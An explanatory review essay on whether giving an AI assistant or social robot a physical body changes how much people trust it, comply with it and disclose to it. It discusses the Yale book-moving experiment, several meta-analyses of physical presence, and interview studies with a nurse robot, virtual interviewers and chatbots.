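# Does giving an AI assistant a body make people trust it more, tell it more, and come to harm?

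## The question and the terms it depends on

Someone who worries about drinking too much might type about it to an AI assistant in a chat window, mention it to a smart speaker in the kitchen, or tell a small tabletop robot that turns its head towards them and nods. All three devices can ask the same question ("How much did you drink last week?"), and the same language model, an AI system trained on text, can supply their words. Whether the person answers the robot differently is part of what *The virtual and the physical* calls the "embodiment question": how does giving a machine a body affect the people who use it?

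The question here is whether a body leads people to trust an assistant more and tell it more, and whether they come to harm as a result. It matters most where users are vulnerable or the information is private, such as in therapy, elder care or a child's bedroom. It also bears on why anyone builds social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) point out in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* that most of these robots never need to lift or move anything to do their job, and that an animated character on a screen would be simpler and cheaper. So the main reason to pay for a body is how people respond to it, and that response is also the reason for concern.

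### Having a body and being in the room

"Embodiment" has many meanings. Deng and colleagues list six from a single earlier taxonomy, one of them broad enough to cover a bacterium and the liquid it swims in. For assistants, embodiment means having a body that users perceive, and that body is physical unless the word "virtual" comes before "embodiment". Physical presence is narrower because it also requires the machine to be in the same room as the user. A robot on a video call is embodied but not physically present.

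The explanation of many results depends on this distinction. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed experiments on robots and animated characters and found that people responded no differently to the two when both appeared on a screen. Li took this to mean that people's reactions depend more on presence than on the physical body itself. The physical presence effect is the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen.

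Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being, and it doesn't depend on being in the same place. A friend's voice on the phone can produce a lot of it, while a robot standing idle in a corner may produce very little. Deng and colleagues instead define social presence as the degree to which a person's perceptions of a robot shape the interaction with it. Because that definition already includes an effect on behaviour, anyone testing whether the feeling changes what people say needs to measure the feeling separately.

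### Trusting, obeying and confiding

Trust, as most of these studies use the word, is a user's belief that a system is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on what the system says or does. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies of how people use AI advice. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and they warn that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person can distrust a system and still rely on it because they have no alternative. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was poor at mathematics but used it because nobody else would answer at two in the morning.

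In the literature on AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. That definition works well for tasks with a right answer but badly for companion robots. Someone who stops phoning their daughter because the robot is easier company has not accepted any wrong advice, yet most people would say they rely on it too much. For assistants with bodies, over-reliance is therefore better defined as relying on a system more than its performance or the user's own interests justify. A high trust score cannot establish over-reliance in this sense. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that one would have to know whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance, and whether the user's actions fit the risk of the task.

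Self-disclosure is telling another party something about oneself. *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being* (Laban, 2023) describes many ways researchers have measured it. They can ask speakers how much they feel they revealed, have observers rate the answers, count words and seconds, score the emotional tone of the text, or analyse pitch and loudness. These measures can disagree, partly because the amount someone says differs from how personal it is. Five minutes of talk about last summer's holiday scores higher on every measure of quantity than a single sentence about self-harm. Measures of intimacy try to capture how personal a disclosure is, and they distinguish descriptive intimacy, which concerns personal facts ("I take antidepressants"), from evaluative intimacy, which concerns opinions, judgements and emotions ("I'm ashamed of needing them").

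A questionnaire score, a followed instruction and a confession are three different outcomes, and a finding about one does not transfer to the others. The best figures on how weakly they are linked come from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 146 studies that compared machine partners with human partners of equal performance. People felt less social presence with machines, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, but the pooled differences were close to zero for self-disclosure (0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.21) and for behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty (−0.02). For self-reported trust, the estimate was −0.11 and the evidence was ambiguous. People can evidently feel less social presence with a partner and still disclose just as much. However, the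 disclosure figure rests on only nine studies, and because the meta-analysis compares machines with humans, it does not measure what a body adds to a machine.

### Five versions of the same assistant

Experiments on that narrower question compare some pair, or occasionally three, of the following forms.

| Form | What the user meets | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the room | A physical body within reach | |
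| Robot on a screen | The same body, by video | Physical presence |
| Virtual agent | An animated character on a screen or in a headset | The physical body |
| Voice | Speech from a phone or smart speaker | Any visible face or gesture |
| Text | Words in a chat window | The voice, and the user usually types instead of speaking |

Voice and text assistants are disembodied agents. A smart speaker is a physical object, but its assistant still counts as disembodied because users experience it as a voice, and the casing doesn't look at them or nod.

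The table shows why comparing a robot with a text chatbot cannot isolate the effect of the body, because four things change at once. If people say more to the robot, the cause might be its presence, but it might equally be that talking takes less effort than typing or that a written message feels more permanent. To isolate the effect of presence, an experimenter has to compare a robot in the room with the same robot on live video, using the same script and voice. Testing whether a physical body has a different effect from a drawn one requires showing both on a screen.

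Behaviour also complicates the comparison, because a body gives designers new things for the machine to do. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people disclosed more about themselves to a robot when it listened actively. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people disclosed less when the robot shared more about itself. Two possible explanations discussed in the paper are that the robot's disclosures seemed inauthentic and that its references to past conversations worried people about privacy. Both studies changed the robot's conversational behaviour without changing its body. So an experiment that compares a robot that nods and murmurs encouragement with a smart speaker that waits in silence partly measures the effect of active listening.

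Many researchers keep the conversation constant by running a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a machine that appears to act by itself. Laban used this method throughout, and participants learned of the deception only at the end. The operator can follow one protocol across every form of the assistant, and the method let researchers study conversational robots before software could hold a conversation. However, participants are responding to a human's timing and comprehension. The method also depends on participants believing the deception, because those who suspect a hidden operator may hold back for reasons unrelated to the assistant's body. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which people gave more personal details to an on-screen interviewer when they believed it ran automatically than when they believed a person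 was operating it from another room.

### Why a body might draw people out, and why it might silence them

Two theories give reasonable grounds for expecting a body to increase disclosure. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed the first, that computers are social actors, in the 1990s. On their account, human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, and mostly humans, gave off rich social signals, so people respond socially to a machine that gives off similar signals, without deciding to. A robot that gazes, gestures and leans forward gives off more of these signals than a voice does. The second is media richness theory, which Richard Daft and Robert Lengel devised in the 1980s to explain how managers choose between channels. It ranks media by how many cues they carry and how fast they allow feedback, with face-to-face talk at the top. Applying it to robots stretches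 it beyond its original purpose, but a robot in the room would clearly rank above a chat window.

Lucas and colleagues summarise research in which cues such as attentive gaze, open posture, nods and follow-up questions build rapport, and people who feel that connection disclose more. Social penetration theory treats disclosure as reciprocal. As *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes the theory, disclosure also grows broader and deeper as trust builds over repeated meetings. A participant in *If I Can See You* (2026) expected people to tell more to "a real friend rather than a voice on your phone", but that study concerned virtual bodies and recorded what people expected to do.

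The social-actor theory has also lost some support. Its founders held that experience with computers should make no difference to the effect. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the classic test, which checks whether people rate a computer more kindly when they answer on that same machine than on another one next door. The original study found a clear difference with about ten people in each group. Heyselaar found none with 132 participants, and suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues instead that the threshold for treating a machine socially has risen, and that researchers should now find which features push a machine over it. A body could be one of those features. Or people may respond socially to robots only because robots are still new, as desktop computers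 were in 1994. An experiment that lasts one session cannot show which explanation is right.

The opposite prediction is that a body makes people disclose less. People hold back when they worry about being judged, which is called evaluation apprehension, and a machine that does not judge should relieve that worry. There is good support for this. Lucas and colleagues review studies in which people answered more honestly on a computer than to a human interviewer, apparently because it felt more anonymous, with the largest effects for illegal, unethical or stigmatised matters. But if people confide in a machine because nobody is there, giving it a face and a physical presence could make them confide less. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, links higher social presence with stronger feelings of judgement, and cites a study in which people disclosed shame more readily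 to a bare voice than to an agent with a visible form. Laban describes students who felt less embarrassed about undressing and giving their weight in front of a "technical box" than in front of a social robot. In one health interview, people admitted to less undesirable behaviour when a nurse robot asked than when an on-screen agent did.

Both mechanisms, rapport and apprehension, could well be real. Laban thinks people want a listener that feels social but that they know is an object and won't judge them, which is a difficult combination to achieve. Virtual interviewers may achieve it. Lucas and colleagues found that soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form, so rapport seems to increase disclosure beyond what anonymity does alone. The sample was small (29 people, five of whom were left out of the analysis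 because of technical failures), and the effect in a larger second sample only approached significance. The result also might not carry over from an interviewer on a screen to one with a body in the room. If rapport and apprehension have opposite effects on disclosure, the topic should determine which effect is stronger. A body would then make people more open about their work or hobbies and less open about drink, debt or sex. An experiment that averages over topics could find no difference because these two effects cancel out.

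### From a body to harm

The claim that bodies endanger users has three parts. A body has to raise trust, the trust has to lead to disclosure or reliance, and the disclosure or reliance has to cause harm. Each part needs its own evidence.

The evidence on whether a body increases trust is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker, although in one of them trust in the robot rose over later sessions. Trust plausibly leads people to disclose more, but this is hard to establish because people may also come to trust whoever they have already confided in. A body can also affect disclosure without changing trust, as when someone thinks a robot is perfectly reliable but still feels too embarrassed to answer it.

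The link from disclosure to harm needs the most care, because disclosure is often good for people. It can help them cope with stress and find support, and Lucas and colleagues wanted soldiers to reveal more because those who hide their symptoms go untreated. The harm comes from what follows disclosure, such as a poor response or a leaked record. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and that the association was stronger among those who disclosed more. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion and tell it more. The finding also comes from chatbots, so it isn't evidence about the effect of a body. The stakes are still serious, since 18% of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts.

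A body can lead to harm even when people neither trust the assistant nor tell it anything. Deng and colleagues count sensors as part of a robot's body, and a robot that turns to face whoever is speaking has to find that person first, typically with cameras and microphones. These can also pick up the state of the room, a tremor in the voice, an argument next door, or a visiting child who never agreed to be recorded. Measures of self-disclosure don't count this information because nobody chose to disclose it. If a company stores the recordings, a leak can hurt people whether or not they trusted the robot. An experiment in which users say less to a robot than to a chat window therefore doesn't show which of the two collects more about them.

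## The Yale book-moving experiment and the dispute over physical presence

In an early and fairly clean test of the physical presence effect, Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) at Yale University had people move books with a humanoid robot. Some participants were in the same room as the robot. Others worked with it over live video, so they saw the same body and the robot could still respond to them. The experimenters set several small tasks to observe how participants greeted the robot, cooperated with it, trusted it and kept a distance from it.

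People readily greeted the robot and worked with it, and its physical presence made little difference to either. The trust task was an unusual request, which Deng and colleagues describe as throwing books into the trash, and participants were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room. They also gave the present robot more personal space and, in questionnaires, described a more positive interaction with it overall.

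Pointing is ambiguous on a flat screen, so the trash result may have arisen because people on the video side couldn't tell which books the robot meant and left them alone. Bainbridge and colleagues checked this with another version of the video that added three-dimensional information to make the gestures clear. People still complied more often with the robot in the room.

### What "trust" meant at Yale

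The trust task measured compliance, that is, whether people carried out the robot's odd request. In the terms used here, that is closer to reliance than to trust, and several states of mind could produce it. Participants might trust the robot, believing it has a good reason for wanting the books gone. They might find it awkward to refuse a robot waiting in the same room. Or they might assume that the experimenters wrote the request and that nobody at Yale would let a robot destroy books anyone needed. That assumption applies just as much over video, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two groups. Awkwardness can explain the gap without requiring any belief about the robot's competence or intentions.

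Later researchers have classified the same behaviour differently. Deng and colleagues count it as task performance, alongside scores in negotiation games and the number of moves in a puzzle, which is odd because a participant who refuses to throw away good books has arguably performed better. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) borrowed the comparison between a coach in the room and a coach on live video, combined it with prompts from Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, and called the outcome compliance. Compliance seems the most accurate label. It still matters for over-reliance, perhaps more than a trust score does, and the experiments with an emergency evacuation robot tested it with higher stakes.

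The personal space result is harder to interpret because a robot with moving arms, unlike a monitor, can hit someone. People may have stood further from the robot out of ordinary caution rather than social respect.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to conversation. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that a robot in the room occupies the space around the user's body, which gives them a common basis for attending to the same thing and referring to places. That should help when a robot points at a pile of books, but it is much less obvious that it helps when a robot asks how much someone drank last week. Participants in the Yale experiment didn't have to tell the robot anything private, so the experiment supports a claim about following requests but didn't test disclosure.

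### Counting the experiments for and against

One experiment with one robot can't settle much, so reviewers have tried to combine it with others. Li surveyed 33 experimental works and judged the direction of their measured effects. Li found that robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on video or animated characters on a screen, and that people viewed them more positively. People also performed better with a robot beside them than with one on video. Robots and animated characters did equally well when both were on a screen. Together, these findings are the main support for the view that a robot's presence matters and its physical body in itself does not.

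Statisticians call this kind of tally vote counting. It gives an experiment with 15 people the same weight as one with 500, and a slight advantage the same weight as an enormous one. It can also hide a real effect. Suppose that a robot in the room really does raise trust scores by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and that ten teams each test this with 20 people per group. Only two or three of the teams would probably get a statistically significant result, so a reviewer who counted significant findings would conclude that presence usually does nothing. The tally can also exaggerate an effect, because if teams tend not to publish experiments that found no difference, the published results will look nearly unanimous.

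Deng and colleagues used a similar method on a larger set of 65 studies, which appeared in major robotics venues between 2003 and 2017. They found solely positive results for the physical body in 63.1% of the studies. Another 15.4% were mixed but leaned positive, 15.4% were neutral, and the remaining 6.1% leaned or pointed the other way. On how people perceived the machine, 43 of 57 experiments favoured the physical robot, seven favoured the alternative and seven were neutral. On task performance, 37 favoured it, three went against it and 12 were neutral. (These last figures add up to 52, although the review gives the total as 57.)

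This looks like a comfortable majority, and Deng and colleagues call it strong support, but they are more suspicious of the neutral results than of the positive ones. They suggest that the neutral findings on perception may come from other features of the experiments or from noisy measurement. That may be right, but design quirks can produce positive findings just as easily, for instance when the physical robot gestures more than its on-screen counterpart. The review also combines comparisons with virtual characters and with disembodied agents, so its percentages do not isolate the effect of physical presence as the Yale experiment did. Since that experiment is one of the 65, the review does not independently confirm it.

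Deng and colleagues generally favor bodies in their review, but they write that disembodied agents should suffice for tasks in which users have to reveal personal information. They think a home companion benefits from a body because it depends on a relationship. They give this advice while discussing an experiment by Segura and colleagues, whose participants chose to interact more with a physical robot than with its virtual version but did not rate it correspondingly higher. Deng and colleagues cite no measurement of disclosure to support the advice, so it is best read as a reasonable guess. It is also awkward to apply, because users end up revealing personal information to home companions too.

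### Averaging the effects instead

A meta-analysis improves on a tally by using the size of each effect. Its main result, the pooled effect, is an average across studies that usually gives larger studies more weight. Robot researchers often express this as a correlation, *r*, between the kind of robot people met and how they responded, where zero means no relation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) follows the usual convention that 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one.

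The usefulness of the average depends on its 95% interval and on the heterogeneity of the studies. The 95% interval is roughly the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, so a wide interval means that the average is still uncertain. Heterogeneity is how much the studies' results differ beyond what chance would produce. It is commonly measured by I², which estimates the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. Xu and colleagues treat an I² above 75% as considerable heterogeneity and one below 40% as a sign that the results are consistent.

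Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, applied this method to 34 studies. They included only studies that tested both a robot in the room and a version of the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. This avoids comparing one team's physical robot with another team's on-screen or virtual one. They pooled results for anthropomorphism (how far people see human qualities in the machine), social presence and engagement. The figures below exclude a few studies that they identified as outliers.

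| Outcome | Studies | Pooled *r* | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The meaning of the sign is not given in the article's main text, but the rows of its results tables have labels such as "non-physical", "screen" and "VR", which suggests that a negative number means a lower score for the robot that isn't in the room. If so, the physically present robot scored higher on average in all three comparisons. For social presence, that difference comes from the screens (−0.25, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.04), while the estimate for virtual reality is practically zero, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.45.

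Esterwood and colleagues conclude that non-physical robots are viable substitutes in research and that their result directly contradicts the earlier qualitative reviews. These conclusions are stronger than their data support. With groups of equal size, the interval for social presence runs from about 0.9 of a standard deviation in one direction to about 0.3 in the other. It is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect large enough to matter to anyone designing a robot. To show that two things are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval fits inside that limit. This interval is too wide to pass any sensible version of that test.

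The heterogeneity is a separate problem that more studies would not necessarily fix. With an I² of 79%, an average near zero may describe very few of the individual experiments. Physical presence could raise social presence in some settings and lower it in others, and the average would hide both effects. Esterwood and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers ask when physical and non-physical robots differ, rather than whether they do.

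### Behaviour and questionnaires

The effect of physical presence may depend on how it is measured. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found that physical robots did better on outcomes that researchers observe directly but not on those that people report about themselves. That meta-analysis grew out of work on the effects of human-like design, so it was not simply a larger version of the Yale comparison. Its finding would help explain compliance in particular, because someone can feel pressure from a robot in front of them and do what it asks, then give it an ordinary score on a questionnaire. The Yale results fit this pattern only partly, because the questionnaires there also favoured the physically present robot.

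Esterwood and colleagues did not find the same split, but they had little data with which to test for it. Engagement was the only one of their three outcomes with enough observed behaviour to pool. Five studies gave an average of −0.17, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.26. Esterwood and colleagues describe this as a contradiction of Roesler and colleagues, but the interval is too wide to support that. The behaviours also differ in kind. Engagement here includes where people look and how long they stay, and someone may look at a robot for a long time without obeying it.

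A preregistered comparison (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance), presented in March 2026, gives a little more support to the split. In the study, 61 people worked with a physical robot and 39 with its virtual twin in a headset, with the same game, procedure and robot behaviour. The two groups' questionnaire answers, including those on trust, did not differ significantly, but people took longer over the tasks with the physical robot. It is hard to say whether they were being careful or real objects are just slower to handle.

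### Trust itself

Esterwood and colleagues did not pool results on trust, although they treat their three outcomes as drivers of trust. The closest to a direct answer is *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a 2025 preprint that combined 30 studies with 1,944 participants. It covers acceptance, a broad category with eight parts, including trust, anxiety, enjoyment, the intention to use a robot and actual use. The overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The effect on trust was not significant, and the estimates for the separate parts ranged from −0.13 to 0.16.

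This is better evidence for a small effect than anything in the table above, because the interval is much narrower. If these studies are representative, physical presence changes acceptance only slightly or not at all on average. But the overall interval is not an interval for trust. Acceptance also includes enjoyment, anxiety and other measures, so the average could stay the same even if trust changed. Results again varied between studies to a moderate or high degree, and the type of display, the field of application, the person's role and the type of measurement did not explain the variation.

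All of these meta-analyses compare a robot in the room with a robot on a screen or in a headset, not with a voice assistant. A robot on a screen already has a face and can look at the user and gesture, so a null result might mean only that a visible body has the same effect on a screen as in the room. A robot and a smart speaker might still differ greatly, or not at all. Answering that question requires experiments that compare the two directly, and the pooled figures for presence should not be quoted as an answer.

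### What the robot does, and what the task is

Xu and colleagues give some reason to think that a robot's behaviour matters more than its location. They pooled 44 effects from 4,147 people on how social cues, such as a human-sounding voice or eye gaze, change trust in robots. They defined robots loosely enough to search for chatbots and voice assistants too. The overall effect was small, between 0.14 and 0.17. (They give a range because some articles reported a result only as "not significant". Counting those results as zero gives the lower figure, and leaving them out gives the higher one.)

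Movement had an effect on trust of 0.20 to 0.31 and facial cues 0.17 to 0.28, while a more human-like appearance had an effect of only 0.10 to 0.12, so a static human-like body seems to add little. Language, which doesn't require a body, had an effect of 0.22. In their parallel analysis of social presence, Xu and colleagues found no sign that cues worked differently when the robot was physically present. This fits the idea that gaze and gesture have much the same effect on a screen, though the finding rests on only 25 effects. Unlike the Yale experiment, which tested whether people would throw away a book for a robot, the trust figures describe only what people say about robots, because Xu and colleagues excluded articles that measured trust through behaviour.

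Touch may also explain some of the disagreement. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* cites work in which a physical body raised social presence when people could touch the robot, but had no effect or a negative one when they couldn't. A plausible reason is that a body in the room invites contact, so people are slightly disappointed when they can't touch it, as they wouldn't be with a picture. Combining studies of robot pets that people can stroke with studies of humanoids behind a table would then produce the kind of scatter that the meta-analyses report.

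The effect of the task can also outweigh the effect of the body. *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026) describes people who connected wires with help from an AI agent, either online or with real parts. Average scores for trust and competence were lower in the physical version (4.87 against 5.74), and so were scores for social presence (4.09 against 5.55). These results run opposite to the presence effect, but the two tasks also differed. Online, people dragged and dropped pictures of wires, while in the physical version they interlocked connectors and perceived a risk of live current. They probably trusted the agent less because a mistake looked more dangerous. Physical stakes could also make users more cautious with a home robot that helps with medication or a transfer out of bed than they would be with a chat window.

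### The claim in 2026

Researchers still repeat the strong version of the claim. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026), which reports field trials of a human-like robot for remote communication, states that physically present robots elicit more trust than agents on a screen, citing a single earlier work. *Responsible Personalisation* concludes that a physical body "actively amplifies" people's social, cognitive and emotional responses, but the evidence it cites suggests that a body only sometimes does so. In healthcare research, people followed instructions more and reported more trust with a robot than with a tablet. In another experiment, a robot tutor in the room produced larger learning gains than a voice or an on-screen version. But in a study of children, the body made no significant difference to attraction or involvement, and the physical agent was more enjoyable only when it gestured.

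Two meta-analyses from 2026 bear on the dispute indirectly, although neither pools results comparing trust in physically present and on-screen robots. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of robots on learning depended heavily on the comparison. Robots improved learning by 0.75 standard deviations compared with no training. Compared with human teachers, their average advantage was 0.31, but that combined a large gain when the robot assisted a teacher (0.88) with almost no difference when it replaced one (−0.06). An estimate of a robot's effect on learning is meaningless without knowing what the robot was compared with, and the same is true of trust.

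Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026), in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, pooled 165 studies with 54,917 people to examine what happens when a commercial agent makes customers feel they are dealing with someone. That feeling was associated with higher satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and more weakly with well-being. Its effects were weaker in emotionally charged encounters and in long-term ones. The studies covered many kinds of agent and looked only at customers, so they don't show whether having a body makes a difference. But therapy and elder care are emotional and long-term, and most experiments on presence are neither. Deng and colleagues note that most studies involve short interactions, and they expect first impressions from a robot's body to matter less as people learn what it can do.

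## A health interview by a nurse robot and by an on-screen agent

A few years before the Yale study, a nurse robot at Carnegie Mellon University asked people how much they weighed, whether they flossed and whether they had ever deliberately hurt someone's feelings. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues designed this interview for *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007) to find out whether researchers could use an animated character in place of a robot, because robots are hard to obtain and maintain. Their design also separates the effect of having a physical body from the effect of having that body in the room.

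The researchers recruited 113 people from in and around the university, with an average age of 26, and randomly assigned each of them to one of four interviewers. Nineteen people met an animated character on a computer monitor, and another 19 met the same character on a large projection screen. The researchers had modelled the character to look like Pearl, a robot about 1.35 metres tall. Another 38 people met Pearl by live video from another room, shown on a large screen, and the remaining 37 met Pearl in person, a little over a metre away.

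All four interviewers asked their questions aloud in a synthetic male voice. Participants typed their answers, and the text appeared on a display below the interviewer's head. The interviewers asked about exercise and diet, then asked some questions from the Crowne-Marlowe scale, a list of common failings and rare virtues. Psychologists use the scale to detect people who want to look good, since hardly anyone can truthfully deny every failing on it. The conversation took 10 to 15 minutes. Participants then filled in a long survey beside a bowl of candy bars and health bars. The experimenters counted the bars afterwards and found that no interviewer had influenced people's eating more than the others.

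| Interviewer | Words about own bad behaviour | Minutes of conversation | Rated trustworthiness | Rated lifelikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character on a monitor | 28.6 | 12.6 | 3.64 | 2.8 |
| Character, projected | 22.6 | 13.0 | 3.89 | 3.0 |
| Robot on live video | 16.3 | 13.8 | 4.04 | 3.4 |
| Robot in the room | 15.7 | 13.7 | 4.33 | 3.9 |

People wrote significantly more about their own bad behaviour to the characters than to the robots. The two robot groups did not differ significantly, and neither did the two character groups. So this is an effect of robot against agent, and it gives no support to the idea that a robot's presence in the room makes people hold back. (Groups of this size could easily miss a modest effect of presence, though a gap of 0.6 words gives no hint of one.)

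This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Li's survey, where presence mattered and the physical body did not. The closest comparison of the body alone is between the projected character (22.6 words) and the robot on video (16.3 words), but Powers and colleagues report no separate test of that pair. The two also differed in size. Although the researchers describe the projected character as life-size, its head was about 40 centimetres tall on the screen, and Pearl's was about 18.

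The result is also weaker than it looks in the table. The reported statistics imply that only about 90 of the 113 participants contributed word counts. People wrote less about their failings when the robot asked, but Powers and colleagues found no reliable difference in whether they admitted to a failing at all, only a slight tendency to deny more to the robots.

### The robot people liked best and told least

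People rated the robot in the room highest on almost every measure. They found talking to it the most helpful and enjoyable, and judged it the most competent, responsive and respectful. They also spent about a minute longer with either robot than with the characters, so the short answers do not look like an attempt to end the conversation.

The interviewer rated most trustworthy therefore received the fewest words, which is a problem for any argument that a body raises trust and that trust then leads people to disclose more. However, these are group averages, and Powers and colleagues do not report whether people who trusted a given interviewer more also told it more. They also tested the personality ratings together rather than one at a time. The gap in trustworthiness between the two robots (0.29) is not much larger than its standard error, which works out at about 0.23.

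Powers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar split, in which people felt closer to a robot rabbit but took more advice from an on-screen one. They recommend on-screen agents for collecting personal information and robots for companionship at home, much as Deng and colleagues later did. The word counts give some support to using agents to collect personal information, although the agent that did better was an animated character with a face, not a disembodied one.

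### Did people fear the robot's judgement?

Powers and colleagues had predicted, from research on how people act in the presence of others, that participants would disclose less to the robots. Participants did use fewer words with the robots, and the researchers took this as a sign of greater evaluation apprehension, or worry about being judged, but they did not measure that worry.

The details only partly fit the explanation. People didn't tell the robot in the room less than the robot on video, as they should have if being near the robot caused the worry. A feeling of presence doesn't explain the result either, because participants rated their sense of sharing a place and a real discussion with the interviewer almost the same for the character on the monitor (4.2) and the robot on video (4.3), yet wrote far more to the character. Lifelikeness fits better, because participants rated both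 robots as more lifelike than both characters. Perhaps people hold back more when an interviewer seems more able to form an opinion of them.

Distraction might instead explain why people disclosed less to the robot, since someone absorbed in watching a mechanical face may well type shorter answers. The interviewer had mentioned several things people do to keep their minds active, and participants later recalled an average of 2.5 of them after talking with a character, 2.0 after the robot on video and 1.4 after the robot in the room. But while memory was clearly worse with the robot in the room than with the robot on video, disclosure was not clearly lower, so distraction probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

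*It's Only a Computer*, a later experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), did measure the worry. It used a virtual interviewer called Ellie, which nods, smiles and offers sympathetic remarks while screening people for mental health problems. The researchers told some participants that Ellie was fully automatic, and others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. In both groups, a hidden operator actually ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

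Participants who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on fear of negative evaluation (16.54 against 18.61) and on impression management, the tendency to present oneself favourably (56.29 against 59.76). Whether an operator was really there affected neither score. The difference in impression management only just reached significance. The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 recruits, because the researchers removed sessions in which the operator had learned which story the participant had heard, and participants who misidentified who was in control.

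Both scores come from questionnaires and don't measure what people told Ellie. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues separately published what appears to be the same experiment, with evidence from the interviews themselves. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) reports that people disclosed more sensitive information in their open-ended answers when they thought Ellie was automated. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) adds that they showed more intense sadness on video. Ellie's questions included "What's something you feel guilty about?" One participant who believed people were listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

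This is good evidence that fear of judgement makes people hold back from a machine. But everyone in the experiment saw the same face, so it cannot show that a face or a body causes the fear. People held back more when they believed a human was observing them. Pearl may have given that impression more than a cartoon did, since people in 2007 could easily have assumed that someone was operating a moving, talking robot. Powers and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they thought so.

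### Faces and relevant replies

All four interviewers in the Carnegie Mellon experiment had faces, so it could not measure the effect of having a face. Survey researchers have tested that separately, because many surveys use a recorded voice to ask about sex and drugs. In *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (2013), Lind and colleagues tested four interviewers on 235 respondents: a person, a voice alone, and two animated faces, one of which moved more. The same human interviewer supplied the voice for all four and the facial movements for both animations.

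Lind and colleagues then looked at the ten questions on which people had answered the voice and the person differently. On most of them, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to the human interviewer or either animated face. They disclosed little or no more to the animated faces than to the human interviewer, even though they were alone with a computer when they answered the faces. Conrad and colleagues note that people disclosed less to the livelier face than to the stiffer one on some questions, with no difference on others.

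Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found the same pattern with open-ended questions. They assigned 158 students to be interviewed by a voice alone, a virtual interviewer or a human. Trained judges scored the answers, and the students reported how much they had disclosed. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces taken together, and disclosure did not differ significantly between the virtual interviewer and the human. These two experiments are the best evidence that a face inhibits disclosure, although neither involved a robot.

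The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) asked students how much they drank, how often they had been drunk in the past month, how much fruit and vegetables they ate and how often they exercised. The 165 students in the analysis answered a human interviewer, an online form or one of four text chatbots. Two of the chatbots had an animated face and two didn't. In each pair, one made relevant small talk before the health questions and the other made generic small talk. If a student mentioned swimming, for example, a relevant chatbot said something about water sports, while a generic one asked what else the student enjoyed, as it did after any answer.

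The face had no significant effect, but the small talk did. Students reported 2.6 drunken days in the past month to the relevant chatbots and 4.2 to the generic ones. They also reported fewer drinks a week to the relevant chatbots (4.4 against 5.9), although that difference was not significant on its own. They reported only 1.4 drunken days to the human interviewer. Answers about food and exercise hardly changed, as one would expect if embarrassment were the cause. However, nobody knows how much these students really drank, and some who gave high figures may have been boasting.

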